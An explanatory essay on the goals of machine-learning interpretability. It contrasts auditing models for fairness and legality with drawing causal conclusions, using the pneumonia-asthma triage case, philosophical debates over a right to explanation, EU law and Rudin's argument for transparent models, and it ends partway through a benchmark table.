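# Goals of model interpretability: judging whether a model is ethical and learning what causes what

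## Two questions to ask of a trained model

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a trained model arrives at its predictions. Interest in it has grown as banks, courts and hospitals have come to rely on models too complicated for anyone to follow by reading them. Two of the reasons people want interpretable models often get mixed up. Some people want to judge whether decisions based on a model are ethically acceptable, such as whether a bank turns down loan applicants on fair grounds or whether a hospital puts some patients at risk. Others want to learn about the world, and hope that a model that predicts an outcome well will also show what causes it. Both groups may look at the same curve in the same model, but they have to read it differently, as a medical case from the 1990s shows.

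### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project spanning several institutions tried using machine learning to estimate each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyzes some of its data.

Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also tried a less accurate system that learned if-then rules a person could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in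 general.

No doctor would believe that rule as a statement about asthma, but it described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The researchers then decided against trying the neural networks on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthmatics. But they worried about patterns nobody had spotted. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. So the researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change its sign.

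When Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem, they used a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model again gave asthmatics a lower risk. It also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had missed these two patterns, which the researchers suspect have a similar origin. Readability did not reduce accuracy here. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 for a random forest (a much less readable method) and the 0.843 for logistic regression.

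Suppose a hospital wants to know whether this model would harm patients if doctors used it for triage. The asthma term shows that it would, because the model would mark asthmatics as safe to send home, where they would lose the care that had kept them alive. A medical researcher who used the same term to learn whether asthma protects people with pneumonia from dying might conclude that it does. According to Caruana and colleagues, that is false, because asthmatics run a much higher risk when nobody hospitalizes them.

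That last statement rests on medical knowledge, not on the model, because none of the dataset's 46 features (input variables such as age, heart rate and blood test results) recorded the treatment that followed. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* attributes the model's mistake to this gap. Without information about treatment, a triage model can't settle whether asthma itself has some protective effect, but other research has examined the question. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* describes a study that tested the biological hypothesis that immune activation in asthma might make sepsis rarer and milder, using records of patients hospitalized for pneumonia and other infections. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* reports that, in Spanish hospital data, asthma was associated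 with fewer deaths among women who had both pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, even after adjustment for other known factors.

### What a supervised model learns

The pneumonia models were all trained by supervised learning. Developers collect past cases with known features, X, and outcomes, Y. A learning algorithm adjusts the parameters of a mathematical function until its predictions closely match the known outcomes, as measured by a loss function. The developers then check the predictions on cases they held back from training. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) explain that a model trained with cross-entropy, a common loss function for probabilities, approximates the best possible model, P(Y | X), which is how often each outcome occurs among cases with those feature values. For a pneumonia patient, this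 is the share of similar patients who died under the care they actually received. Training rewards the model for getting this share right, regardless of why the patients died.

People have two broad ways of finding out what a model has learned. A transparent model is one whose working a person can follow directly. Caruana and colleagues' model belongs here. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

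where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for a single feature, each fᵢⱼ is a small map for a pair of features, and g converts a probability into log odds. The pneumonia model has 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs. To score a patient, one reads a number off each term and adds them up. Being under 50 contributes about −0.27, being 86 contributes about +0.35, and a full extra point multiplies the odds of dying by roughly 2.7. Because the terms simply add, an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it and leave the others alone.

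A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied after training. Examples in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) include a heat map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier, a simple linear model fitted around one prediction, and a list of the past cases that the model treats as most similar. Developers can keep their most accurate model, however opaque, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the prediction. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. Lipton is also sceptical of easy claims to transparency, because a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

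### Why accuracy isn't enough

Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective of supervised learning, accuracy on held-out test data, doesn't match the real consequences of using the model. An employer who uses a hiring algorithm wants productive employees, but also wants the process to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write ethics into a loss function. People therefore use interpretation to pursue objectives they care about but struggle to formalize.

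Lipton finds five such motives in the research literature: trust, causality, transferability (whether a model will still work when circumstances change), informativeness (whether it gives a human decision-maker useful information), and fair and ethical decision-making. Causality and ethics are the two discussed here.

The causal motive comes from researchers who use models to form hypotheses about nature. A simple regression might reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects. But an unobserved cause of both variables might also produce such an association, so Lipton describes only a hope that interpretation could suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment.

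The ethical motive comes from uses such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A court that relies on these predictions needs to know that they don't discriminate by race, and a high AUC is little assurance of that. Lipton also mentions the European proposals for a legal right to explanation, which raise the problem of showing that an explanation is correct and not just reassuring.

Lipton suggests that, besides interpretation, richer loss functions and performance measures could reduce the mismatch. Another option is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Lipton doubts that it would eliminate fairness problems, because people struggle to define precisely what success would mean for fairness. Methods exist for inferring causes from observational data, but they tend to rely on strong assumptions about what is already known.

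Lipton puts the asthma case under transferability, since the model would stop being accurate once doctors acted on its predictions. Molnar uses it to illustrate debugging. Both choices are reasonable, which suggests that the headings describe what people want from a model rather than what they find in it.

### Audit and inference

Freiesleben and colleagues reduce this variety to two goals, which they think researchers have confused. One is model audit, in which someone examines a model to learn about the model itself, for example to debug it or to check that it meets legal or ethical norms. The other is scientific inference, in which someone examines a model to learn about the part of the world that its data describe. They set out a four-step method for scientific inference.

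The difference affects which facts about a model are useful. An auditor may care about a single weight in a neural network, or about how the model behaves on combinations of features that never occur in reality. If hospital software might receive a garbled patient record, an auditor would want to know what score the model would give it. A scientist has no use for that score, because it corresponds to no real patient. Freiesleben and colleagues think that long-running disputes over how to define a feature's effect or importance come from not saying which of these goals a method is meant to serve.

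In an earlier version of the paper, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) also described a difference in attitude. The auditor, who knows better than the model, distrusts it and checks it against known facts or ethical standards. The scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it, as it is supposed to contain knowledge the scientist lacks.

Both versions of the paper require a careful audit before a model can be trusted for scientific inference, and the earlier one asks for several rounds of auditing and improvement. The pneumonia model illustrates why. Its curve for heart rate shows the same risk everywhere between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but Caruana and colleagues found that no patients had a recorded heart rate in that range. Apparently the people who compiled the records had treated everyone in the range as normal and entered a zero. A scientist who didn't check the data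 might conclude from the curve that all these heart rates are equally safe.

This audit is necessary for scientific inference but not sufficient. The asthma term, unlike the heart rate curve, describes a real pattern among patients. Someone checking whether the model had learned its data correctly would find nothing wrong with the term, but it would still mislead a scientist who took it as a fact about the disease.

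### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The word "cause" adds to the confusion because it also applies to models. If we change the asthma entry in a patient's record from "no" to "yes", leave everything else the same, and run the model again, the predicted risk goes down. The change in the input caused the change in the prediction, and anyone with access to the model can verify this in seconds. A claim that asthma lowers the risk of death in people needs different evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that much of the work on causality in interpretable machine learning concerns only the effects of inputs on predictions, which makes it relevant only to audit.

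Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint more sharply in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, writing that explanation tools by default explain "the model, not the world". Their table sorts claims by whether they are causal or correlational and whether they are about the model or the world. The asthma mistake falls in the cell where someone correctly identifies what drives the model's output and then wrongly assumes that it drives the real outcome. Afroogh and colleagues criticize post-hoc explanations of opaque models, but people can make the same mistake with a transparent one. The pneumonia model was fully readable, and Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to draw causal conclusions from a model because they can read it. They add that the curves would shift if someone added or removed correlated features and retrained the model. In Lipton's example of a flu-risk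 model, even the sign of the weight on vaccination may change depending on whether the features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

A causal graph is a diagram in which each arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The graph for the pneumonia case connects asthma, intensive care and death. One arrow runs from asthma to intensive care, because doctors respond to asthma. Another runs from intensive care to death, because the care saves lives. The third runs directly from asthma to death and represents whatever effect the disease itself has.

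Which role a variable plays in such a graph depends on the question:

- A **mediator** is a variable through which one variable affects another. For someone asking how asthma affects death, intensive care is a mediator.
- A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. For someone asking how intensive care affects death, asthma is a confounder, since it influences both.
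- A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. Death is a collider here, because arrows from asthma and from intensive care both point into it.

Intervening on a variable, written do(x), means setting it to a value from outside rather than observing that it has that value. In the graph, intervening on intensive care removes the arrow from asthma to intensive care, because doctors no longer decide who gets the care. Some invented numbers show how much the difference can matter, assuming that patients within each group get intensive care purely at random.

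| | Receive intensive care | Die with it | Die without it | Die overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

Asthmatics do worse than other patients both with and without intensive care, but fewer of them die overall because nearly all of them receive it. An accurate model without a treatment feature would therefore predict a lower risk of death for asthmatics. If a hospital used that prediction to send them home, their death rate would rise from 6.5% to 20%.

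The table also shows that "asthma lowers the risk of death" is true in one sense. In this imaginary hospital, asthma improves a patient's chances because of how doctors react to it. The statement is false as a claim about the direct arrow, which is the claim a medical researcher would care about.

Colliders cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the hospital gave intensive care by lottery to half of each group, so that asthma and intensive care were unrelated. Among the patients who died, 20% of the asthmatics would have received intensive care, against 25% of the others. This association appears only because death, the collider, is held fixed. A similar effect may explain the Spanish figures. If asthma and severe pneumonia each make admission more likely, asthmatics in hospital will tend to have milder pneumonia than the other patients there. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with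 COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019* offers selection bias and milder illness at admission as possible explanations.

Freiesleben and colleagues place supervised models on the lowest rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. This rung covers associations, such as how strongly pupils' grades in Portuguese and mathematics are correlated. The next rung covers interventions, such as how much tutoring in Portuguese would improve pupils' mathematics. The top rung covers counterfactual questions about individuals, such as whether a particular pupil would have done better in mathematics with early tutoring. Moving up the ladder takes causal assumptions that training on past cases doesn't supply.

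Triage needs an answer from above the lowest rung. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that doctors wanted to know the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care. In the notation above, this is P(death | asthma, do(care = c)) for some fixed level of care c. The developers instead trained their models to estimate P(death | asthma), because that was what the records contained. The first quantity is hard to estimate from real records because doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care, which makes severity another confounder. Randomizing care would remove this confounder, but as Caruana and colleagues point out, doing so to get better data is usually unethical.

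## Why ethical judgement is thought to require transparency

The pneumonia researchers didn't use their most accurate models on patients because they couldn't find out what else those models had learned. Many writers on the ethics of machine learning similarly hold that nobody should use a model for serious decisions about people unless someone can find out how it reaches them. The case for this kind of transparency rests on three arguments, which concern acceptable reasons, contesting decisions and answering for them. The transparency can come from either a readable model or an accurate post-hoc explanation.

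### Accuracy and acceptable reasons

1. Whether a decision is acceptable depends partly on the reasons behind it.
2. Accuracy figures only compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so a model can score well whatever its reasons.
3. Therefore accuracy figures can't show that a model's decisions are acceptable, and someone has to examine how the model reaches them.

Lipton gives the example of police forces that use crime forecasts to decide where to send officers. People might trust the forecasts to be accurate and still doubt that the model accounts for racial bias in its training data, or for its own part in keeping some neighbourhoods over-policed. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, repeat a well-known story about an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Standard performance measures would not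 have exposed the problem.

Accuracy figures clearly don't show why a model makes its decisions. The argument that judging a model's ethics therefore requires transparency is weaker, because people can test a model for things other than accuracy. Yoon and colleagues describe how one research team found that a proprietary health insurance algorithm, applied to millions of Americans every year, was biased against Black people. The team could not see how the algorithm worked and relied on large, detailed datasets instead. Yoon and colleagues think that seeing how it worked would have made the research much easier, which is a weaker claim than that the research required it.

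In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a simple, readable algorithm that allocates donated organs on fair grounds, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system needn't make people trust it. But the example also supports the case for transparency, because anyone who reads the algorithm will find the rule about sports cars, while an auditor who only compares outcomes would find it only if they thought to ask what patients drive.

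### Contesting a decision

1. People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them.
2. To do so, they have to point to something wrong with the grounds of the decision, such as a false entry in a record or a rule that shouldn't apply to them.
3. They can't do this without knowing the grounds.
4. Therefore whoever makes the decision must disclose its grounds.

According to Lipton, an explanation is useful for this purpose only if it presents clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offers a natural way to contest those claims and change the decision if they are false. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it turned down a loan because of two missed payments in March. The applicant can check this against bank statements. If the bank says only that the applicant's overall profile is weak, the applicant has no specific claim to check.

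The bank has to provide a way to change the decision, and no improvement to the model can do that. Similarly, Vredenburgh (2021) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people refused state benefits can't overturn the refusal with an explanation alone. They also need an appeals process, which is of little use to them if they don't know whether they should appeal.

One objection is that people can sometimes contest a decision with much less than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. The employers used personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although no employer had explained its decision.

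Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant may learn that an employer rejected them because of their credit score without knowing that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a questionable sign of it. To contest the decision, the applicant needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant.

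That may still be far less than a full account of the model. Vredenburgh's example is an algorithm that the Australian government used to find people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the next six would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits. Once public campaigns had publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debts using the general rule and their own records, without knowing exactly how the algorithm had handled their case. A large neural network may have no rule this short, which raises the question of whether a simplified description is good enough.

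### Answering for a decision

Vredenburgh argues mainly from what institutions owe the people under their power. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the dismissals. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain.

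Vredenburgh argues that the teachers had a right to an explanation:

1. People have a right to a protection if it guards a weighty and widespread interest against a threat, does so better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost.
2. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within institutions that they can't realistically avoid.
3. Opaque algorithms and opaque bureaucracies threaten this interest.
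4. Explanations protect it better than other information does, at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Informed self-advocacy means being able to influence the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar makes the related argument that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, which opaque computer systems may make impossible.

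People who want to influence a rule or challenge its use need to know what it is and the main reasons for it. Planning ahead instead requires knowing what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards. A borrower, for example, needs to know what helps people repay loans, which is not the same as what raises a credit score. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to US credit scores, just by asking for higher credit limits, which makes them no better able to repay. An audit of the scoring model can't supply the causal knowledge that Vredenburgh has in mind, because that knowledge is about borrowers. As Vredenburgh says, producing it requires social science.

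The claim about cost is the most vulnerable part of the argument. Vredenburgh points out that an explanation simple enough for most people to use may leave out too much to be effective, while one tailored to each person might work but could cost decision-makers too much to produce. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions explain their rules at a high level and give people free experts to help apply them. Caseworkers used to provide this help in Indiana's welfare system. When the state tried automating eligibility decisions, people received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

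This answer assumes that a simplified description of a complex model will be accurate enough. Vredenburgh accepts that sometimes it won't be. In those cases, when the stakes are high and an institution distributes harms or entitlements, the right to an explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to follow the rules. When the institution distributes other benefits, more abstract explanations may be enough, provided that everyone is equally well placed to use them. Karlan and Kugelberg reject the conclusion in *No right to an explanation* (2025), arguing that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

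### Krishnan: transparency is only a means

Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical property provides it. People often want it only as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or having good grounds to believe a prediction. If those ends can be achieved in other ways, insisting on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem and discourages people from looking for others.

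In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) reviews the alternatives to transparency that Krishnan proposes. To avoid discrimination, developers can measure how a model treats different groups, test it on synthetic data, and look for bias in the training data. A model's reliability may be enough to justify believing its predictions, since on some respected theories of knowledge a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If a doctor and a model disagree about a diagnosis, it helps to know which indicators each used, and people can find this out without following the model's calculations.

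Buijsman largely accepts the point about discrimination, but says that these methods aren't guaranteed to catch everything and that explanations could still help. Krishnan also allows explanations a role, as "one tool among many which may prove useful against discrimination". Buijsman objects more strongly to the other two substitutions. A model that is reliable in general may still go badly wrong on an unusual case, and software that flags the case as unusual doesn't show whether the model handled it sensibly. Similarly, if a doctor and a model reach different conclusions from the same indicators, listing the indicators doesn't settle which is right, so people who disagree in this way ask each other for reasons.

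Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that only transparency can reveal unfair treatment of groups. It is weaker against the argument about contesting decisions, because a rejected applicant who learns that the model treats groups equally still doesn't know what to challenge. Krishnan also makes an exception for science, where people may need interpretability to get causal explanations from a model.

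### London: tested results matter more

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that people should judge medical models as they do treatments, by testing how well they perform. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes his argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century, though its mechanism remains uncertain. Theories about why a treatment should work have sometimes misled doctors into harming patients, and clinical trials are a better guide. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk. London argues that without some assurance of benefits that make up for this risk, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice".

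London also holds that knowing what a dataset can support matters more than being able to read the model. The pneumonia case partly supports this, because anyone who noticed that the records left out treatment could have predicted trouble with a triage model before looking inside it.

Buijsman replies that London should compare diagnostic models with doctors, not drugs, because the models help to make decisions about treatment. A doctor who does not know how lithium works can still explain the decision to prescribe it, for instance by citing trials on similar patients. London could answer that a doctor who follows a well-tested model can cite its tests in the same way. Buijsman concedes a similar point, that people may trust doctors more for their track record than for their reasons.

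Hatherley and colleagues accept that patients' health is what matters but deny that accuracy guarantees it. Clinicians have to act on a model's output for it to help patients, and research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would produce better results. They do so more often when they find the algorithm opaque. A somewhat less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore help more patients. Whether it does will vary by hospital and model, so this claim needs to be tested in trials of the kind that London favours. Hatherley and colleagues also note that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. The readable pneumonia model, for example, slightly outperformed a random forest.

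Yoon and colleagues imagine a well-tested model that mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so that a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. A doctor who could follow the model's faulty reasoning and relied on the model anyway bears more of the blame than one who used a completely opaque model. Transparency therefore affects who is accountable, even when two models perform equally well. This may not always be an improvement, because developers could use transparency to shift responsibility onto busy doctors.

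London's position is more persuasive in medicine than elsewhere because patients and doctors usually want the same outcome, while a defendant or a loan applicant may want to dispute the standard used to judge them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

### Zerilli: a double standard for machines

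Some critics object to holding machines to a stricter standard than people. John Zerilli and three co-authors argued in 2019 that human decision-makers are often wrong about their own motives and hide this, even from themselves, by making up reasons afterwards. Courts and employers accept the reasons people give without examining their brains, so the critics say it is unfair to reject a model for having calculations that nobody can trace.

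*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) builds on this by proposing that machine decisions be explained the way people explain one another's actions, in terms of beliefs and goals. Such an explanation is often enough to judge whether a person's action was justified. Someone playing against a chess computer can make sense of its moves by treating it as an agent that knows the rules and wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits. Zerilli argues that an explanation of an automated decision will often be sufficient if it has roughly this form and lets people track how the system behaves, even if it is incomplete or unfaithful to the underlying computation.

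Hatherley and colleagues think the comparison with human minds is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether. But they point out that it doesn't rule out preferring transparent ones, which may have advantages that neither opaque models nor people can offer. Vredenburgh goes further and argues that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because explaining an algorithm takes fewer resources. A biased model can also affect more people than a biased loan officer, because a lender may apply the same model to every applicant.

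Zerilli's proposal also requires someone to check that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals tracks the model's behaviour. An explanation that fits the model's past decisions could still fail on the next one.

### Justification without explanation

Babic and colleagues think the debate has been about the wrong kind of reasons. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the action. In their example, John donates blood because the blood service will test it for a disease he fears he has. This motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have seen a doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

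Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are supposed to give motivating reasons but fail to, because they may not describe how the model really works. But to judge a decision morally, people need normative reasons, which they can look for without examining the model's inner workings. An appeal court does roughly this when it asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, without trying to discover what really motivated the judge. They conclude that people need a right to justification rather than explanation, and that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it.

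Babic and colleagues apply this to a queue of 100 patients waiting for kidneys. The first 50 are all white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the other 50 are all Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Without knowing anything about how the algorithm works, Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify his place.

They then weaken their case by adding that the order would arguably have been justifiable if a coin flip had decided it. Checking whether that happened requires finding out how the system produced the queue. They also suggest that society may want to keep race out of such decisions whatever the consequences, and nobody can confirm that a model does so without learning what affects its output. Even the appeal court has an exception, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge, because evidence that the trial judge took a bribe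 would matter.

The distinction is useful, but we still need to know a model's actual reasons, because a hospital could offer an excellent medical justification for a queue that its software had in fact sorted by race. The argument does show that explanation isn't enough, since someone who knows exactly which features lowered Tom's position still has to decide whether those features should count.

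### What the law requires

European law has moved towards requiring the actual reasons for a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

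The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied even contradicted the result, suggesting that her credit was very good.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Like Lipton, it tied this right to being able to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A good justification also fails if it differs from what the agency actually did. Trade secrets don't remove the right. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its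 algorithm* explains that the company can't use them to withhold information from the authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a 2023 ruling treats credit scores as such decisions when a lender or other company "draws strongly" on them, even if that company makes the final decision.

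Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment. People who believe that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most of the Act's other transparency rules concern companies. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers must make high-risk systems clear enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, so it is worth checking the amended text.

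The United States has no general right of this kind, but since the 1970s the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Vredenburgh contrasts this with US employment discrimination law, under which employers have to justify a hiring practice only once there is evidence that it is unfair, such as a troubling statistical pattern. The credit rule covers every refusal, however the lender reached it, but the official commentary on the rule has long allowed lenders to name a factor, such as length of residence, without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The applicant can then check whether the lender's dates are correct, but may have no way to tell whether the lender should have considered length of residence at all.

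## How a model is examined for unfair reasons

An auditor with access to a lender's model and records can find out much more than a rejected applicant can. Auditors have several methods for this, and people often misread the results because the methods detect different things. A small invented lender makes the differences easier to see. It scores applicants with the formula

score = 2 × income − 3 × postcode flag

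and approves anyone who scores 6 or more. Income is in tens of thousands of dollars, and the flag is 1 for applicants from certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. Applicants belong to two equally large groups, A and B. Group membership is a protected attribute, meaning a trait such as race or sex on which decisions may not or should not turn. Everyone earns $40,000, so income is always 4. The flag applies to 10% of group A and 60% of group B.

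Unflagged applicants score 8 and get the loan, while flagged applicants score 5 and don't. The lender therefore approves 90% of group A and 40% of group B.

An auditor might check whether the model uses the protected attribute directly, with group membership as an input. This lender's model does not. The auditor might instead look for a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute. The postcode flag is one, since 86% of flagged applicants belong to group B. Or the auditor might only want to know whether outcomes are unequal, whatever the reason. In this case, they clearly are.

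### Reading a transparent model

If the model is transparent, the auditor needs only the model itself to see which inputs it uses. The lender's formula has only two terms, income and postcode, so it doesn't use group membership directly. The formula doesn't show that the postcode flag is a proxy for group membership. To learn that, the auditor has to find out which groups live in which postcodes.

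*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a short example from criminal justice. It is a rule list, a series of if-then statements, that an algorithm called CORELS produced from Florida data. The list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone who reads the first rule can see that the model uses sex directly.

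The other example is a scorecard with five lines. A person gets a point for having two or more prior arrests, for instance, and another for being 18 to 24 at release, but loses a point for being 40 or older. A total of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

These models look handmade, but algorithms find them by searching for the best balance between accuracy and brevity. For a rule list, CORELS minimizes

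(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be very slow, but CORELS finished this one in under a minute.

In an additive model like the one for pneumonia, the auditor checks each curve for jumps and slopes that seem hard to defend. The features' contributions also explain each prediction exactly, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes. A flagged applicant at our lender gets 8 points for income and loses 3 for postcode, ending one point short.

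### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it would be an equivalent model, and developers could use it instead. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

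An explanation can also match a model's predictions while relying on different features, which is a particular problem in fairness audits. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica built a simple linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that this doesn't follow, because COMPAS may respond to age and criminal history in a nonlinear way. Since both are correlated with race, a linear stand-in could give race a weight that it doesn't have in COMPAS. Similarly, a stand-in for our lender that approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B would match 75% of the lender's decisions, although the lender doesn't use group membership. An auditor who trusted the stand-in would wrongly conclude that the lender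 uses group membership directly, when it actually uses a proxy.

Some of Rudin's other reasons are more practical. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, most people's forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see at once if the model were transparent.

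Rudin thinks companies resist transparent models partly because they can't charge much for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. One possible remedy is to ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker one is to require organizations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the transparent alternatives are.

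### Whether transparency costs accuracy

London's objection to giving up accuracy for readability applies to lending too. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) write that people often have to choose between interpretable models with limited performance and opaque ones. A less accurate lending model would unfairly turn away more people who would have repaid.

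Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and debts. The three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and found that it performed no worse. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more.

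Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this might happen so often. Some outcomes are noisy, meaning that two people with identical records may behave differently. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many different models will perform about equally well. The larger this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. Image recognition is different because a photograph that shows a chair always shows a chair, and very complex models have an advantage there.

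Recent benchmark results are less favourable to Rudin. *TabAbax* (2026) uses Elo ratings to rank 99 methods and settings on 51 datasets from the benchmark that *TabArena* (2025) introduced. A 400-point Elo lead means winning about 91% of the time.

| Method | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-ranked model | 1,957 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,400 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (additive curves), tuned | 1,220 |
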